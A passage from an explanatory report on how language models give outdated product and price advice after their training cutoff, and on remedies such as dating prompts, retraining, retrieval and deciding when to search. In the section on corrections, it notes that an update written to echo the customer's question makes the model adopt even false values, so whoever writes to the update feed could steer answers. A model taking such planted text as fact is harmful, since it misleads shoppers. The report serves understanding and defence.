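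That overall rate depends on the mix of code that the team chose. The models chose the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time in code originally written with it, but 9% to 18% of the time in code written with the new one. The team had found about twice as many uses of the new functions as of the old, so the surrounding text can outweigh how often each function appears overall. Similarly, if a shopper mentions a three-year-old computer, a model may be more likely to recommend parts from that period, though nobody seems to have measured this.

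Old and new functions with similar uses caused more trouble. The deprecated share was about 50% to 70% for PyTorch, which had moved many functions without changing how they work, compared with less than 20% for NumPy, a library for numerical work. The pattern was weak across the eight libraries, but it suggests similar trouble with product lines where only the last digit of the name changes.

More recent studies show that the problem persists, though they measure it in different ways:

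- Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 models a description of a recent library change and asked for code that used it. About a quarter of the programs did not adopt the change. Only 16% of those failures used the old function, while 42% left out the required function altogether, so old habits were not the main cause.
- *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored programs twice, first accepting only current functions and then accepting deprecated ones that still ran. For one adapted model, the more lenient rule raised the success rate by 29 percentage points, to 74%. A test that checks only whether a program runs would miss this entirely.
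- *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) found 204 uses of deprecated functions in projects made with Lovable, a tool that builds web applications for people who don't program. The study blames the large share of old code in training data, but takes that explanation from earlier research and did not test it.

The first two research teams used models that were already old by late 2026, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so their percentages may not hold for current coding tools. Lovable's users, like Bonifield's uninformed buyer, are unlikely to recognise an outdated choice.

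### Telling the model today's date

Stating the date is the easiest remedy, but its effect depends on how the developer does it. Nakshatri and colleagues added a "current date" to their questions and saw little improvement. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on AWS, for instance, stayed at 30%. But they chose dates from before each model's cutoff, so the experiment shows little about the effect of giving a model a date a year after its cutoff.

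On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct province for thousands of places. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) examined 67 models, at least 20 of which had knowledge of the reform. When asked which province an old address was in, with no date given, 14 of those 20 answered with only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

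Page counts suggest why a date can help so much. Suppose 40 of the 50 pages about the new graphics card mention 2026, but only 10 of the 1,000 pages about the old one do. The new card then leads by four to one among pages that mention 2026.

The position of the date also matters. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, but Phan and Nguyen found that this often failed in a smaller follow-up with 80 addresses. With today's date there and no written reasoning before the answer, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. When eight models reasoned first and the question itself began with "as of" and the date, seven never gave the old province alone. For most models, the date worked better in the question than in the system prompt. The follow-up ran each question only once and tested an unusual kind of fact, so a shop should repeat it with its own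 products. The shop's software can easily add the date to each customer's message.

The system prompt's weakness fits the results of van Adrichem and colleagues, who trained a small model to expect the current year in the system prompt and then tested it with 351 different years. The model named the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. In other models, the tense matched for between 0.3% and 53% of the years, and larger models did not reliably do better. A model that correctly states the date may still write, and perhaps recommend, as if it were an earlier year.

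Adding a date can have side effects. Phan and Nguyen cite a study in which changing only the date in the system prompt moved scores by up to 14 points on tests unrelated to time. A date can help a model choose the newer of two watches it has read about, or warn that its knowledge is six months old, but it can't supply missing facts, such as what Google launched in August.

### Asking for confidence or an admission of ignorance

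A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so answers they rate as 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. Calibration is harder on open questions, and *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes models that stay highly confident on unfamiliar topics and rarely express uncertainty in words.

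Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. This would have exposed the error when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, but a stale answer would probably pass, because the model would name the same best-selling card each time. A model's stated confidence has the same weakness, because at best it reflects how strongly the training text supports an answer, and 1,000 old reviews are strong support for the old card. Good calibration scores offer little reassurance either, because a test with an answer key from the training period counts a stale answer as correct.

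Telling a model to say "I don't know" helps in a similar range of cases. It can prevent invented claims about new products, although models differ greatly in how well they follow the instruction, as the refusal rates in the news quiz showed. It does little when nothing indicates that a fact the model learned is out of date. A stronger instruction may also make the model withhold sound advice about products that its training data covers well.

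An instruction is safer if it works even when the model is confident. The developer can put the model's cutoff date in the prompt, since models often get their own cutoff wrong, and require a date on every claim about what is newest, cheapest or best. "As of June 2026, Google's newest watch was the Pixel Watch 4" is still true in December. The date gives the shopper a reason to check for a newer watch, though the shopper won't learn from the answer that the Pixel Watch 5 exists.

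## Updating the model or fetching the facts

A date on an answer shows the shopper how old the advice is, but it doesn't supply newer facts, such as the name of the Pixel Watch 5. A developer can train such facts into the model's weights, or leave the weights unchanged and have the system retrieve a page that states them. For facts that keep changing, the evidence favours retrieval. Training still helps with knowledge that changes more slowly, including the background a model needs to search well.

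### Training on newer text

Continued pretraining resumes a model's original training, using documents published since its cutoff. It is the most thorough way to update the weights and usually the most expensive, though it costs much less than training a new model.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated eleven years of such updates. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 114 Common Crawl dumps, released between May 2013 and July 2024, in order. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch with cutoff dates roughly two years apart, each on text from all the dumps up to its cutoff. Updating the single model took 440 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, while the seven fresh models took 1.16 trillion in total, 2.6 times as many. With the best update method, the single model nearly matched the fresh ones at predicting unseen pages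 from the whole period.

That method used replay, which mixes older documents into each update. *Beyond Static Models*, a 2026 survey, describes replay as a common and often effective guard against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge while a model learns something new. When the TiC-LM model trained only on new text, it got much worse at predicting older pages. But when every month so far got an equal share of the training, the newest month made up less than 1% of the last update, and the model learned too little from it. Reserving half of each update for the newest month balanced old and new knowledge better.

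Replay also preserves facts that the developer wants to replace. It helped on stable subjects such as mathematics, but could hurt on the programming site Stack Overflow and PyTorch documentation, where the right answer changes quickly. Consumer electronics is probably more like PyTorch, since each old buying guide in the replayed text trains the model again to recommend the Vivoactive 5.

Removing repeated text is risky too. Li, Armandpour and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within each month, because comparing across months might discard an updated page on which only a few facts had changed. A product page with a new price could be lost this way.

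Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Using one machine with eight H200 chips, they trained each model on educational web pages from after its cutoff, then tested it with multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about the news. Five of the six models improved on news from after the cutoff, and the average change was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's average score across thirteen general tests changed by less than 0.01.

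Those averages combine many gains and losses. OLMo 2 7B, which gained the most, went from wrong to right on 25.3% of true-or-false questions about newer events and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Across all the settings the team tried, models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of this must be luck, since a model that guesses on true-or-false questions will often change its answer. Still, no setting produced large gains with almost no losses, so a shop that updates its model this way would need to recheck answers that used to be right.

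The training collection favoured educational pages over commercial ones, so the study doesn't show how well a model learns from product listings. The team also recommends updating a model before training it to act as an assistant, so the developer has to repeat the assistant training after each update. Companies that build models could do this perhaps every few months, but it doesn't suit a shop whose prices change every day.

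### Smaller changes to the weights

Fine-tuning trains a model on a small, chosen set of examples, often questions with the desired answers, and can teach it new facts. *PASTA* (2026), a method that trains a model on paraphrased news facts, raised accuracy from 2% to as much as 82% on questions about facts the model hadn't known. The paraphrases matter because a model that has learned one sentence about a product may not answer a question that is worded differently.

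An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of the model contains a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + B × A

where B is a grid of 4,096 by 8 and A is a grid of 8 by 4,096. Full training would adjust about 16.8 million numbers in this layer, while LoRA adjusts 65,536. The shared dimension, 8 in this example, is the adapter's rank. Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA matched or nearly matched full training when the rank was at least 128. It saved computer memory but no time, because each training step still has to run the whole model. An adapter is also easy to undo, since removing it restores the original model.

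Editing methods aim to change one fact at a time. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, distinguish editors that alter the existing weights, such as ROME and MEMIT, from those that keep the edits in an add-on module, such as GRACE and WISE. ROME, for example, calculates a change to one layer so that the subject's name leads to the new fact. But facts are connected, and Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, notes that edits often fail to carry over to questions that combine several facts. A model edited to name the Pixel Watch 5 as Google's newest watch might still give the Pixel Watch 4's battery life when asked how long Google's newest watch lasts on a charge.

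None of these methods provides a source to cite for the answer. They also require access to the model's weights, which a shop that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

### Storing a fact and knowing when it applies

*Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) compares adapters directly with retrieval. The goal is a model that remembers both versions of a changed fact and chooses between them by date. If a user prefers Boston and later switches to Seattle, the model should answer Boston when asked about a time before the switch and Seattle when asked about a time after it.

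The team kept the 3 billion weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fixed. In each of three runs, they trained adapters on 140 invented personal facts, including 25 pairs of old and new values. When answering, the model received only the question, a clock signal and a fixed numerical tag. The clock turned the current time into 31 numbers, 30 of them from waves of different lengths.

One version of the system, which used a technique known as FiLM, could multiply the model's internal values by numbers derived from the clock. The other could only add to them. Multiplication should help the model work out how old a fact is, since for a current time a and a recording time b

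sin(a − b) = sin a · cos b − cos a · sin b

The terms on the right-hand side are products of the wave values for the two times. In a small preliminary test, a simple classifier sorted facts by age with 93% accuracy when it could multiply and 40% when it could only add. With one more layer, both versions reached about 98%.

In the main test, the team asked each question twice, once about a time before a change and once about a time after it, and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were right. Each relevant fact was seven days old at the time in question, and the team had excluded ages of five to nine days from training.

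| Method | Pairs answered correctly | Average prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, clock multiplied | 0 of 62 | 5 |
| Adapter, clock added | 0 of 62 | 5 |
| Full dated history in the prompt | 59 of 62 | 1,734 |
| Four retrieved dated records | 62 of 62 | 144 |

The adapters could store facts, and in an earlier test one recalled 92 of 100. They had also looked promising when the team compared only the probabilities of the two answers, at points in time used in training. After an update, the best-tested version gave the new answer a higher probability 79% of the time on average. But in the main test, the adapters never gave both correct answers, whether the clock was running, stopped or shuffled. Because every score was zero, the test can't show whether the adapters used the clock.

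In the two successful methods, ordinary software removed every record dated after the time in question. In a separate comparison, retrieval answered 88% of pairs correctly with this filter and 9% without it, mainly because the model gave the newest value when asked about the past. Without the filter, it still answered 89% of the questions about the later time correctly. Shoppers mostly ask about the present, so a shop would have this problem mainly if its data included next week's prices.

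Adapters had other weaknesses that would matter in a shop. With a fixed amount of training, an adapter recalled all of 20 facts, 88% of 60 and 39% of 150. In a very small test, an adapter invented answers about 7 of 8 attributes it had never learned, though adding examples of declining to answer fixed this. Training an adapter with the added clock took about 28 minutes, which is too slow to keep up with stock levels.

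A model this small is useful for a controlled comparison, because every method used the same model and facts. The results show that a model can learn a fact without learning when to use it, but not that a much larger model would fail. Versions with 7 and 14 billion weights did no better on the easier probability test, but the team did not run them on the main test. The facts were synthetic, and no independent human checked the grading. The task was also harder than a shop's, because a shop needs only the current answer and could train the model to replace the old one.

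### How the balance changes with scale

Singh and colleagues studied the trade-off by training models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens. Each model then answered questions with and without text from a searchable store. The team fitted the results with a formula which, without its scaling constants, is

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · N^(−δ) · (D/N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR)

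N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. L measures how badly the model predicts the right answer, and P is the same measure without retrieval, so the second term is the gain from retrieval. This gain shrinks as the model gets larger or is trained on more text per weight when δ and ζ are positive, as they were on seven of the nine question sets.

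On most of the multiple-choice sets, retrieval improved accuracy more for larger and more thoroughly trained models. Retrieved text raised the probability of the right answer most in small models, but in larger models the increase more often led to a correct choice. A shopper sees only the choice, so this is a reason to pair retrieval with a capable model.

A text store with only one token per model weight, or 3 billion tokens for the largest model, typically gave 91% of the biggest gain the team saw. This doesn't mean a shop can leave out part of its catalogue. The stores held random samples of general web text, where many pages contain similar information, while a particular graphics card's price may appear in only one listing.

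Much of the benefit remained even when the store held only documents from the model's own training data. In the larger models, these documents gave 72% to 92% of the gain from unfamiliar ones. Retrieval therefore also helps with products that appear in the training data but that the model recalls poorly. The advantage of unfamiliar documents generally shrank towards zero as models were trained on more text per weight. But those documents came from the same web collection as the training text and often covered the same facts, whereas pages about a watch launched after the cutoff would contain facts that the training text lacks.

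Once a model had been trained on more than about five tokens per weight, adding a token to the retrieval store helped more than adding one to the training text. Commercial models are probably well above that threshold, but also well outside the range the study tested. The largest model in the study was trained on at most 33 tokens per weight, while Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Öncel and colleagues updated, was trained on about 1,900.

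### The case for putting knowledge in the weights

Answering from the weights is faster than retrieving facts first. Lu and colleagues found that a model with about 7 billion weights began its answer after 32 milliseconds on its own and after 135 milliseconds when it first retrieved Wikipedia passages. Answering from the weights also works when a search service is down or a retailer blocks automated visitors.

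Retrieval and continued pretraining can both make answers worse. When Lu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B five Wikipedia passages with each question, its average score across five sets of questions fell by 9%, while Mistral 7B's rose by 4%. Continued pretraining lowered both models' averages. The questions mostly test long-established facts, so the comparison has little bearing on market news.

Training can also help a model connect facts across long texts. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small memory model on questions and answers drawn from a collection of documents, then had a larger model query it. On questions about whole books and film scripts, the system scored 53.6% with Gemini 3 Flash as the larger model, while the best retrieval method scored 26.6%. On difficult research questions, the two approaches scored nearly the same, at 66.7% and 66.3%. Similar training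 might help a shopping adviser explain how a graphics card's memory affects games, but it won't help the adviser quote today's price.

Background knowledge also improves search. A model that has never read about the Vivoactive 6 can't search for it by name unless an earlier result mentions it. Singh and colleagues found that queries written with knowledge of the correct answer retrieved better material for knowledge-heavy questions. Moving to a newer model can therefore improve recommendations even if every price still comes from a live source.

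### Correcting an old version that is still in view

A shop that puts its whole catalogue in the prompt pays for the model to process the same text with every question. It can avoid this by saving the model's processed version of the text, either unchanged or in a trained, compressed form. Shepard calls both "precomputed memory". Saving this version doesn't change the model's weights, but it goes out of date like they do.

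Shepard tested whether a short correction next to the old material would be enough. Llama 3.1 8B received a text of about 6,000 tokens with one outdated fact, plus a sentence giving the new version. The main questions, such as "What is the battery life of Garmin's newest watch?", required two facts. Shepard kept only questions that the model answered incorrectly from the outdated text and correctly from a corrected copy.

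A single correction fixed about a third of those answers. When the correction was one of 512 updates about various facts, the share fell to 9%, or 24% if a search tool picked out the most relevant updates. For questions that needed only one fact, a single correction fixed about 63% of answers, and the share was about 80% when 32 updates were present.

The results were almost the same whether the model reread the old text or used the saved version, so the same problem can arise with an ordinary prompt. When a price changes, a shop should replace the old listing instead of adding a note below it.

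The wording of the correction mattered much more. When the correction repeated the customer's question before giving the new fact, the model used that fact more than 90% of the time. It also used a false value in the same format 88% of the time, so anyone who can write to the update feed could control the adviser's answers.

Rebuilding the saved memory is safer but takes work. In another experiment, Shepard added patient records to a compressed memory in 13 rounds. Without replaying earlier training material, each late update took about one fifteenth as much work as a fresh build, but after all 13 rounds the memory was not measurably better than one that had never been updated. Replaying half of the earlier material preserved quality with about half the work of a fresh build. Shepard advises rebuilding whenever the facts change, which for live prices would mean rebuilding throughout the day.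 The main results come from one model, and the rebuilding experiment from a single run, so other models may handle corrections better.

### Models built around an external store

Hybrid systems try to combine a trained model's fluency with editable facts. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to look facts up as they write. A program first marked the factual phrases in the training text. The models then learned to predict the surrounding words and when to request a fact, but training did not reward them for memorising the fact itself. When a model requests a fact, it sends its current internal state as a query to a store of facts, copies the best match into the text and continues writing. Every entry in the store has a source document.

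One of these models, with only 360 million weights, scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of hard factual questions, while an ordinary model of the same size and training data scored 1.3%. Without the store, the first model's score fell to 0.5%, so most of that knowledge was outside the weights. Deleting entries from the store was enough to make a model lose those facts. For a shop, deleting the entry for last year's price would remove the model's main way of producing that price.

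The method has to be part of the original training, so a shop can't add it to a model it already uses. Feldman and colleagues have tested it only on small models and mainly on the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. The models don't always look up a fact when they should, and forcing a lookup before the answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

Lu and colleagues added a store to existing models instead. Their system also includes two trained memory modules, which took most of a one-time cost of about 1,800 GPU-hours, but new facts go into a separate list of questions and answers. For each question, the system finds the closest entry in the list, and a small classifier decides whether to trust it. If it does, each next word has the probability

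p = 0.2 × p(model) + 0.8 × p(store)

The stored word gets a probability of at least 0.8, so it is always the most likely word. If the classifier rejects the entry, the model answers as usual.

After the team wrote 200 new facts to the list, accuracy on them rose immediately from 0.5% to at least 99.5% on both models tested. Only one of 400 answers to other questions changed, giving the wrong release date for the film *Call Me by Your Name*. But the team asked about the new facts in exactly the words used to store them, which shoppers won't do. A larger list also makes the system more likely to pick the wrong entry, such as the price of a card whose name differs by one digit.

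New facts stored in a trained module are harder to update. In Quek and colleagues' system, adding a second set of documents meant retraining the memory model on all the documents. Merging two separately trained memories reduced the total training required by a third, but accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points.

### Choosing a method for each kind of fact

None of these experiments used live product data, so the choices below are inferred from how quickly each kind of market fact changes and how long each method takes to update.

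| Market fact | Source of the current version | What training can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Range of products | A dated product list or recent launch news, retrieved for each question | Names to search for and an understanding of product lines, refreshed by moving to a newer model |
| Prices | A price feed or live listing, with old entries replaced | A rough idea of what such products cost |
| Stock | A live request to the shop's stock system | Almost nothing |
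| Product comparisons | Specifications from an editable store with sources, and a new ranking whenever products or prices change | An explanation of what the differences mean for the buyer |

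## Deciding which questions need a lookup

A live price feed helps only when the system consults it. Each lookup costs money, makes the shopper wait and may return a misleading page, but without one the system may still rank last year's watch first. A system can weigh these tradeoffs with a short calculation, though most use cruder methods.

### The calculation

Suppose a fact changes r times a month on average and is as likely to change in one month as in any other. The chance that it has changed at least once after t months is

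p = 1 − exp(−rt)

where exp(−rt) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rt. The system should look the fact up when

p × cost of an error > cost of a lookup

The time t runs from the date when the model's knowledge of the subject starts to drop off to the day of the question. A dated quiz can estimate the starting date. The table below uses t = 12, and its rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

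| Fact | Assumed time between changes | rt | Chance of a change within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector standard (the type of socket a part plugs into) | 60 months | 0.2 | 18% |
| Product line | 24 months | 0.5 | 39% |
| Price | 1 month | 12 | over 99.99% |

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of a lookup from typical commercial prices. It counts the search itself as 500 tokens of the model's own writing, and each token the model reads as a quarter of one it writes. A search that returns 2,000 tokens of text therefore costs as much as 1,000 written tokens, or one cent at an assumed price of $10 per million written tokens.

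If a wrong recommendation costs the shop an assumed $5 in returns and lost business, a lookup is worth its cost once p exceeds 0.2%. Even the connector standard passes that threshold within four days. The shopper's waiting time may matter more than the one cent spent on the lookup, but even if the total cost were 50 cents, a lookup would still be worth it for every row of the table. The rule avoids many lookups only when errors cost little. If an error cost three cents, the threshold would be 33%, and the system could answer questions about the connector standard from memory.

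The risk of error also grows with the number of facts a recommendation depends on. If a buying guide depends on ten independent facts, each 90% likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each fact would have to be about 99% likely to be correct.

### Where the formula fails

Many companies launch products on a regular schedule. Suppose a company releases a new watch every August and the model's knowledge ends in June. With r = 1/12, the formula gives an 8% chance that the newest watch has changed by the end of July and a 22% chance by the end of September, but the true chances are close to zero and close to 100%. A designer who knows the schedule should use the expected launch date instead of the formula.

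The rate at which prices change can also jump. In a shortage, a price that used to change twice a year can change every week. A rate estimated from years when prices were stable would have been far too low during the memory-price shock of 2025 and 2026.

One shortage can raise the prices of many parts at once, so the assumption that facts change independently doesn't always hold. If the ten facts in the buying guide always changed together, the guide would be entirely correct 90% of the time instead of 35%, and entirely wrong the other 10%. Checking one fact would then be enough to determine whether the other nine were still correct.

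Finally, p measures the chance of any change, even a one-dollar price move or a weekend sale. A shopper only needs to know whether the price has changed enough to alter the advice.

### Estimating how fast an answer changes

In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) tested a similar rule. They trained a small language model to predict how long a fact will stay true. A second model, trained on answers from 2018, then answered 322 questions from memory. If the predicted duration made it at least 50% likely that an answer had changed by 2021, the system searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia instead.

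The combined system got 20.5% of the questions right and searched for only 45.7% of them. Memory alone got 17.4% right, and always searching got 19.6%. The lead over always searching is about three questions, too few to show better accuracy. A 50% threshold makes sense if a lookup is half as bad as an error, but that greatly overstates the burden of a lookup for most shops. Zhang and Choi also note that their system ignores when an answer became true, although a watch launched eleven months ago is probably closer to replacement than one launched last week.

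*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) tested whether language models can estimate how often an answer changes from the question alone. The researchers' dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions in twelve classes, from answers likely to change within an hour to answers that should never change. The researchers had Llama 3.3 classify each question 13 times and took the most common class. They also marked 1,121 questions whose answers change at a rate that depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change every few hours during the Games but stays the same between them.

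Six open models then predicted the class. After seeing a few examples, the best model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, chose the exact class 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. In a harder test, the team gave it the same question with two descriptions of the situation, each implying a different class. Gemma was right about 47% of the time with one description and 45% with the other, but it got both right only 14.8% of the time. If the two results were independent, it would have gotten both right about 21% of the time, so the model seems to have often kept the same estimate when the situation changed.

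Because Llama supplied the labels, these scores partly measure agreement with Llama. Six students checked 240 questions, and their majority choice matched the label 76% of the time. Piryani and colleagues did not test any commercial models on the task.

A slightly wrong estimate of how often a fact changes would rarely matter to a shop. After a year, a fact that changes every six months on average has an 86% chance of having changed, and one that changes every twelve months has a 63% chance, so both deserve a lookup. Failing to adjust the estimate to circumstances is more serious, because a price that was steady last year may now change every week.

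### How systems decide

The simplest policy is to search every time. The calculation comes close to supporting this when lookups are easy and errors are harmful, but it assumes that searching never makes an answer worse. Mallen and colleagues (2022) showed in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that it can. They wrote about 14,000 questions on subjects from famous to obscure, such as who directed a given film, and tested a version of GPT-3 with and without the best-matching paragraph from Wikipedia. Adding the paragraph corrected a wrong answer on 17% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 10%. In the latter cases, the paragraph rarely contained the right answer.

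Retrieval corrected 26% of GPT-3's wrong answers and ruined 29% of its right ones. At those rates, even a free lookup would help only if the remembered answer was more likely wrong than right. Current search tools do much better than retrieving a single paragraph, but a shop should measure both rates before deciding to search for everything.

Mallen and colleagues responded with adaptive retrieval, which searches only when the subject's Wikipedia page gets fewer views than a threshold, which they set separately for each type of fact. In the best version, GPT-3 wrote its own background passage for the popular subjects, and accuracy reached 46.5%, 5.3 percentage points above the best single method applied to every question.

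Popularity helps predict whether a model learned a fact, but not whether the fact is still true. A best-selling graphics card is popular, so this rule would leave its price to memory. A designer can combine the two risks. If k is the chance that the model knew the right answer at its cutoff, the chance that its answer is now wrong is roughly

1 − k × exp(−rt)

With k = 0.8, the risk for the product line in the table rises from 39% to 51%.

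Other systems use fixed rules for which subjects require a search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of search by chat assistants, reproduces instructions that require a search for topics such as news, prices and releases. They also require one when outdated information would cause problems, such as an old version of a software library. Rules like these are easy to read and test. But the instructions also tell the model to search when it is "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is current, and this rule may not trigger a search when the model treats a stale fact as current.

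A trained classifier can sort questions before the main model sees them. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) built one in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* from 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them from real users of a chat assistant. Linguists marked each answer as stable or changeable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.906, ahead of the best general-purpose model at 0.875 and GPT-4.1 at 0.807. But it has only those two labels, so it doesn't distinguish a connector standard, which changes slowly, from a price that changes daily.

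The last option is to let the model decide when to search as it writes. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to produce a special marker when it needs to retrieve something. GPT-4 supplied the first examples by judging whether documents from the web would improve a response. A smaller model learned to imitate those judgements and added markers to the main model's training text. Developers can make the system search more often by lowering the marker probability needed to trigger a search, and a shop whose errors lose it money would set it low. However, this training teaches the model when documents generally help and doesn't teach it how old its own knowledge is.

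Later commercial models seem to consider whether an answer could change when deciding whether to search. Pletenev and colleagues put 400 questions to GPT-4o and recorded when it searched. Its choices had correlations of 0.66 and 0.77 with two measures of whether the answer could change, where 1 would be a perfect match. They had a correlation of at most 0.36 with other models' uncertainty about the same questions. The team did not measure GPT-4o's own uncertainty, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model learned to search this way or followed written rules.

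### Too few searches and too many

Recent models handle clear cases well. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models on questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after their training data ended, and on general questions with well-known answers. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions but only 2 of the 200 general ones.

Shopping questions fall between those extremes. "What's the best laptop under $1000?" mentions no recent event, and the model's training data contains many answers to it. In *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, Vikati and Ong asked ChatGPT 132 questions of this kind, three times each, and found that it answered 64.1% from training data alone. The study is undated but treats a 2025 MacBook Air as current, so today's ChatGPT may search more often. Repeated recommendations overlapped more when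 they came from training data (31%) than from web search (14%), so a model that doesn't search can look more dependable than one that does.

Agents that plan several searches sometimes search unnecessarily and sometimes fail to search when they should. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined two such agents, each with 7 billion weights. The first could have answered correctly from memory in 20.2% of its search steps, and the second in 27.7%. In steps without a search, the first was wrong 63% of the time and the second 34%. These error rates probably overstate the number of missed searches, since a step can also fail through bad reasoning.

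The same model can use tools too often on one task and too rarely on another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, a 2026 study of small open models, Qwen3-8B made needless tool calls in 38.2% of arithmetic cases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it missed necessary calls (17.9%) more often than it made needless ones (13.2%). *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that a model's judgement of whether it needs a tool does not consistently predict whether it uses one. A shop can address this with software that asks the model whether it needs current information and automatically runs the search if the answer is yes.

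Training explains some of the excess searching. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent that was rewarded only for correct answers. By step 50 it searched for almost every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. A fixed penalty for each search made the agent skip searches it needed, and its accuracy fell sharply.

The team had the agent attempt each question several times with search and several times without. If it could answer correctly without search, every search reduced its reward. If it needed search, it lost reward only for searches beyond the smallest number that had led to a correct answer. A model with 7 billion weights trained this way averaged 0.97 searches per question and answered 48.7% correctly, while the most accurate rival averaged 2.19 searches and answered 49.8% correctly.

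This method could backfire on market facts, because an answer key as old as the model's knowledge would reward the agent for repeating a stale answer without checking. Common test sets carry this risk. In a sample from Natural Questions, one of the sets used to test the agent, Pletenev and colleagues classified 18% of the questions as having answers that can change.

Searching too much can also make a model worse at admitting that a question has no answer. When Xie and colleagues gave nine models search tools, the models' accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. But on questions about the unknown future, questions with false premises and vague questions, the rate at which they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Telling six of the models that they could decline raised their rate with search from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions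 by only 1.5 points. A model that gives buying advice needs the option to decline when someone asks which graphics card will be the best buy next year.

The same study provides little evidence of how much search helps with current prices. Replacing a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered accuracy only from 71.4% to 71.1%, so few of the answers could have depended on recent facts.

The right number of searches depends on the question. In *AutoSearch* (2026), a model with 14 billion parameters came close to its best accuracy on simple questions after one search. Questions that combined several facts needed up to three, and further searches made the answers worse.

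### Questions that hide their date

A question can depend on current data without mentioning a date, price or product name. A shopper who asks "Is 16 GB enough?" about a new computer's memory may want to know whether it will run current games and still be enough in three years. The answer depends on how much memory new programs need, whether the owner can add more later, and how much more 32 GB costs today. A rule that triggers a lookup only on words such as "price" or "latest" would miss this question.

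Trained classifiers also misjudge questions that contain superlatives. The one built by Pletenev and colleagues wrongly classified "Which tea is the healthiest?" and a question about the most popular social network as having answers that don't change. It also wrongly classified a question about the length of the shortest war in history as having an answer that does. Shoppers often use superlatives, so mistakes like these would be common in shopping questions.

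One remedy is for the system to ask the model which facts the answer depends on, then apply the calculation to the sum of their rates of change. Suppose the needs of common programs change every 36 months on average and the memory standard every 60. After a year, rt = 12/36 + 12/60 = 0.53, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them has changed. Including a price that changes monthly brings the chance close to 100%. The answer itself is less likely to have changed, since 16 GB may remain the sensible choice through many small price moves, but the list of rates still shows which fact to check first.

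The model bases that list on old knowledge, so it may leave out something new, such as a recent kind of program that needs far more memory. A lookup takes little effort, so a shop can reasonably do one by default for any question about what is enough, compatible or best.

A search can't reveal what the shopper wants the computer for. Vague questions were the hardest kind for the models that Xie and colleagues tested, which correctly held back from answering only 27.7% of them without search and 22.0% with it. The adviser should first ask what the computer is for, because someone who edits video needs more memory than someone who writes essays. The reply also narrows what the system has to look up.

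## Fetching current products and prices

Once the adviser knows what the shopper needs, it can search for products. For someone who wants a smartwatch to go with an Android phone, the model writes one or more search queries, reads the short excerpts that come back and opens the most useful pages. The system then records each watch's model number, price, seller and date, and checks whether the seller has it in stock. The query matters most because the later steps use only what the search returned.

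### Searching for last year's names

A model often puts product names from memory into its first search query. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, used a browser's developer tools to read the queries that ChatGPT sends. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes one test in which he asked for the best AI note-taking app without naming any. Before fetching any pages, ChatGPT wrote a query containing seven product names, including Notion AI and Otter. It then ran nine more searches, each restricted to one company's website.

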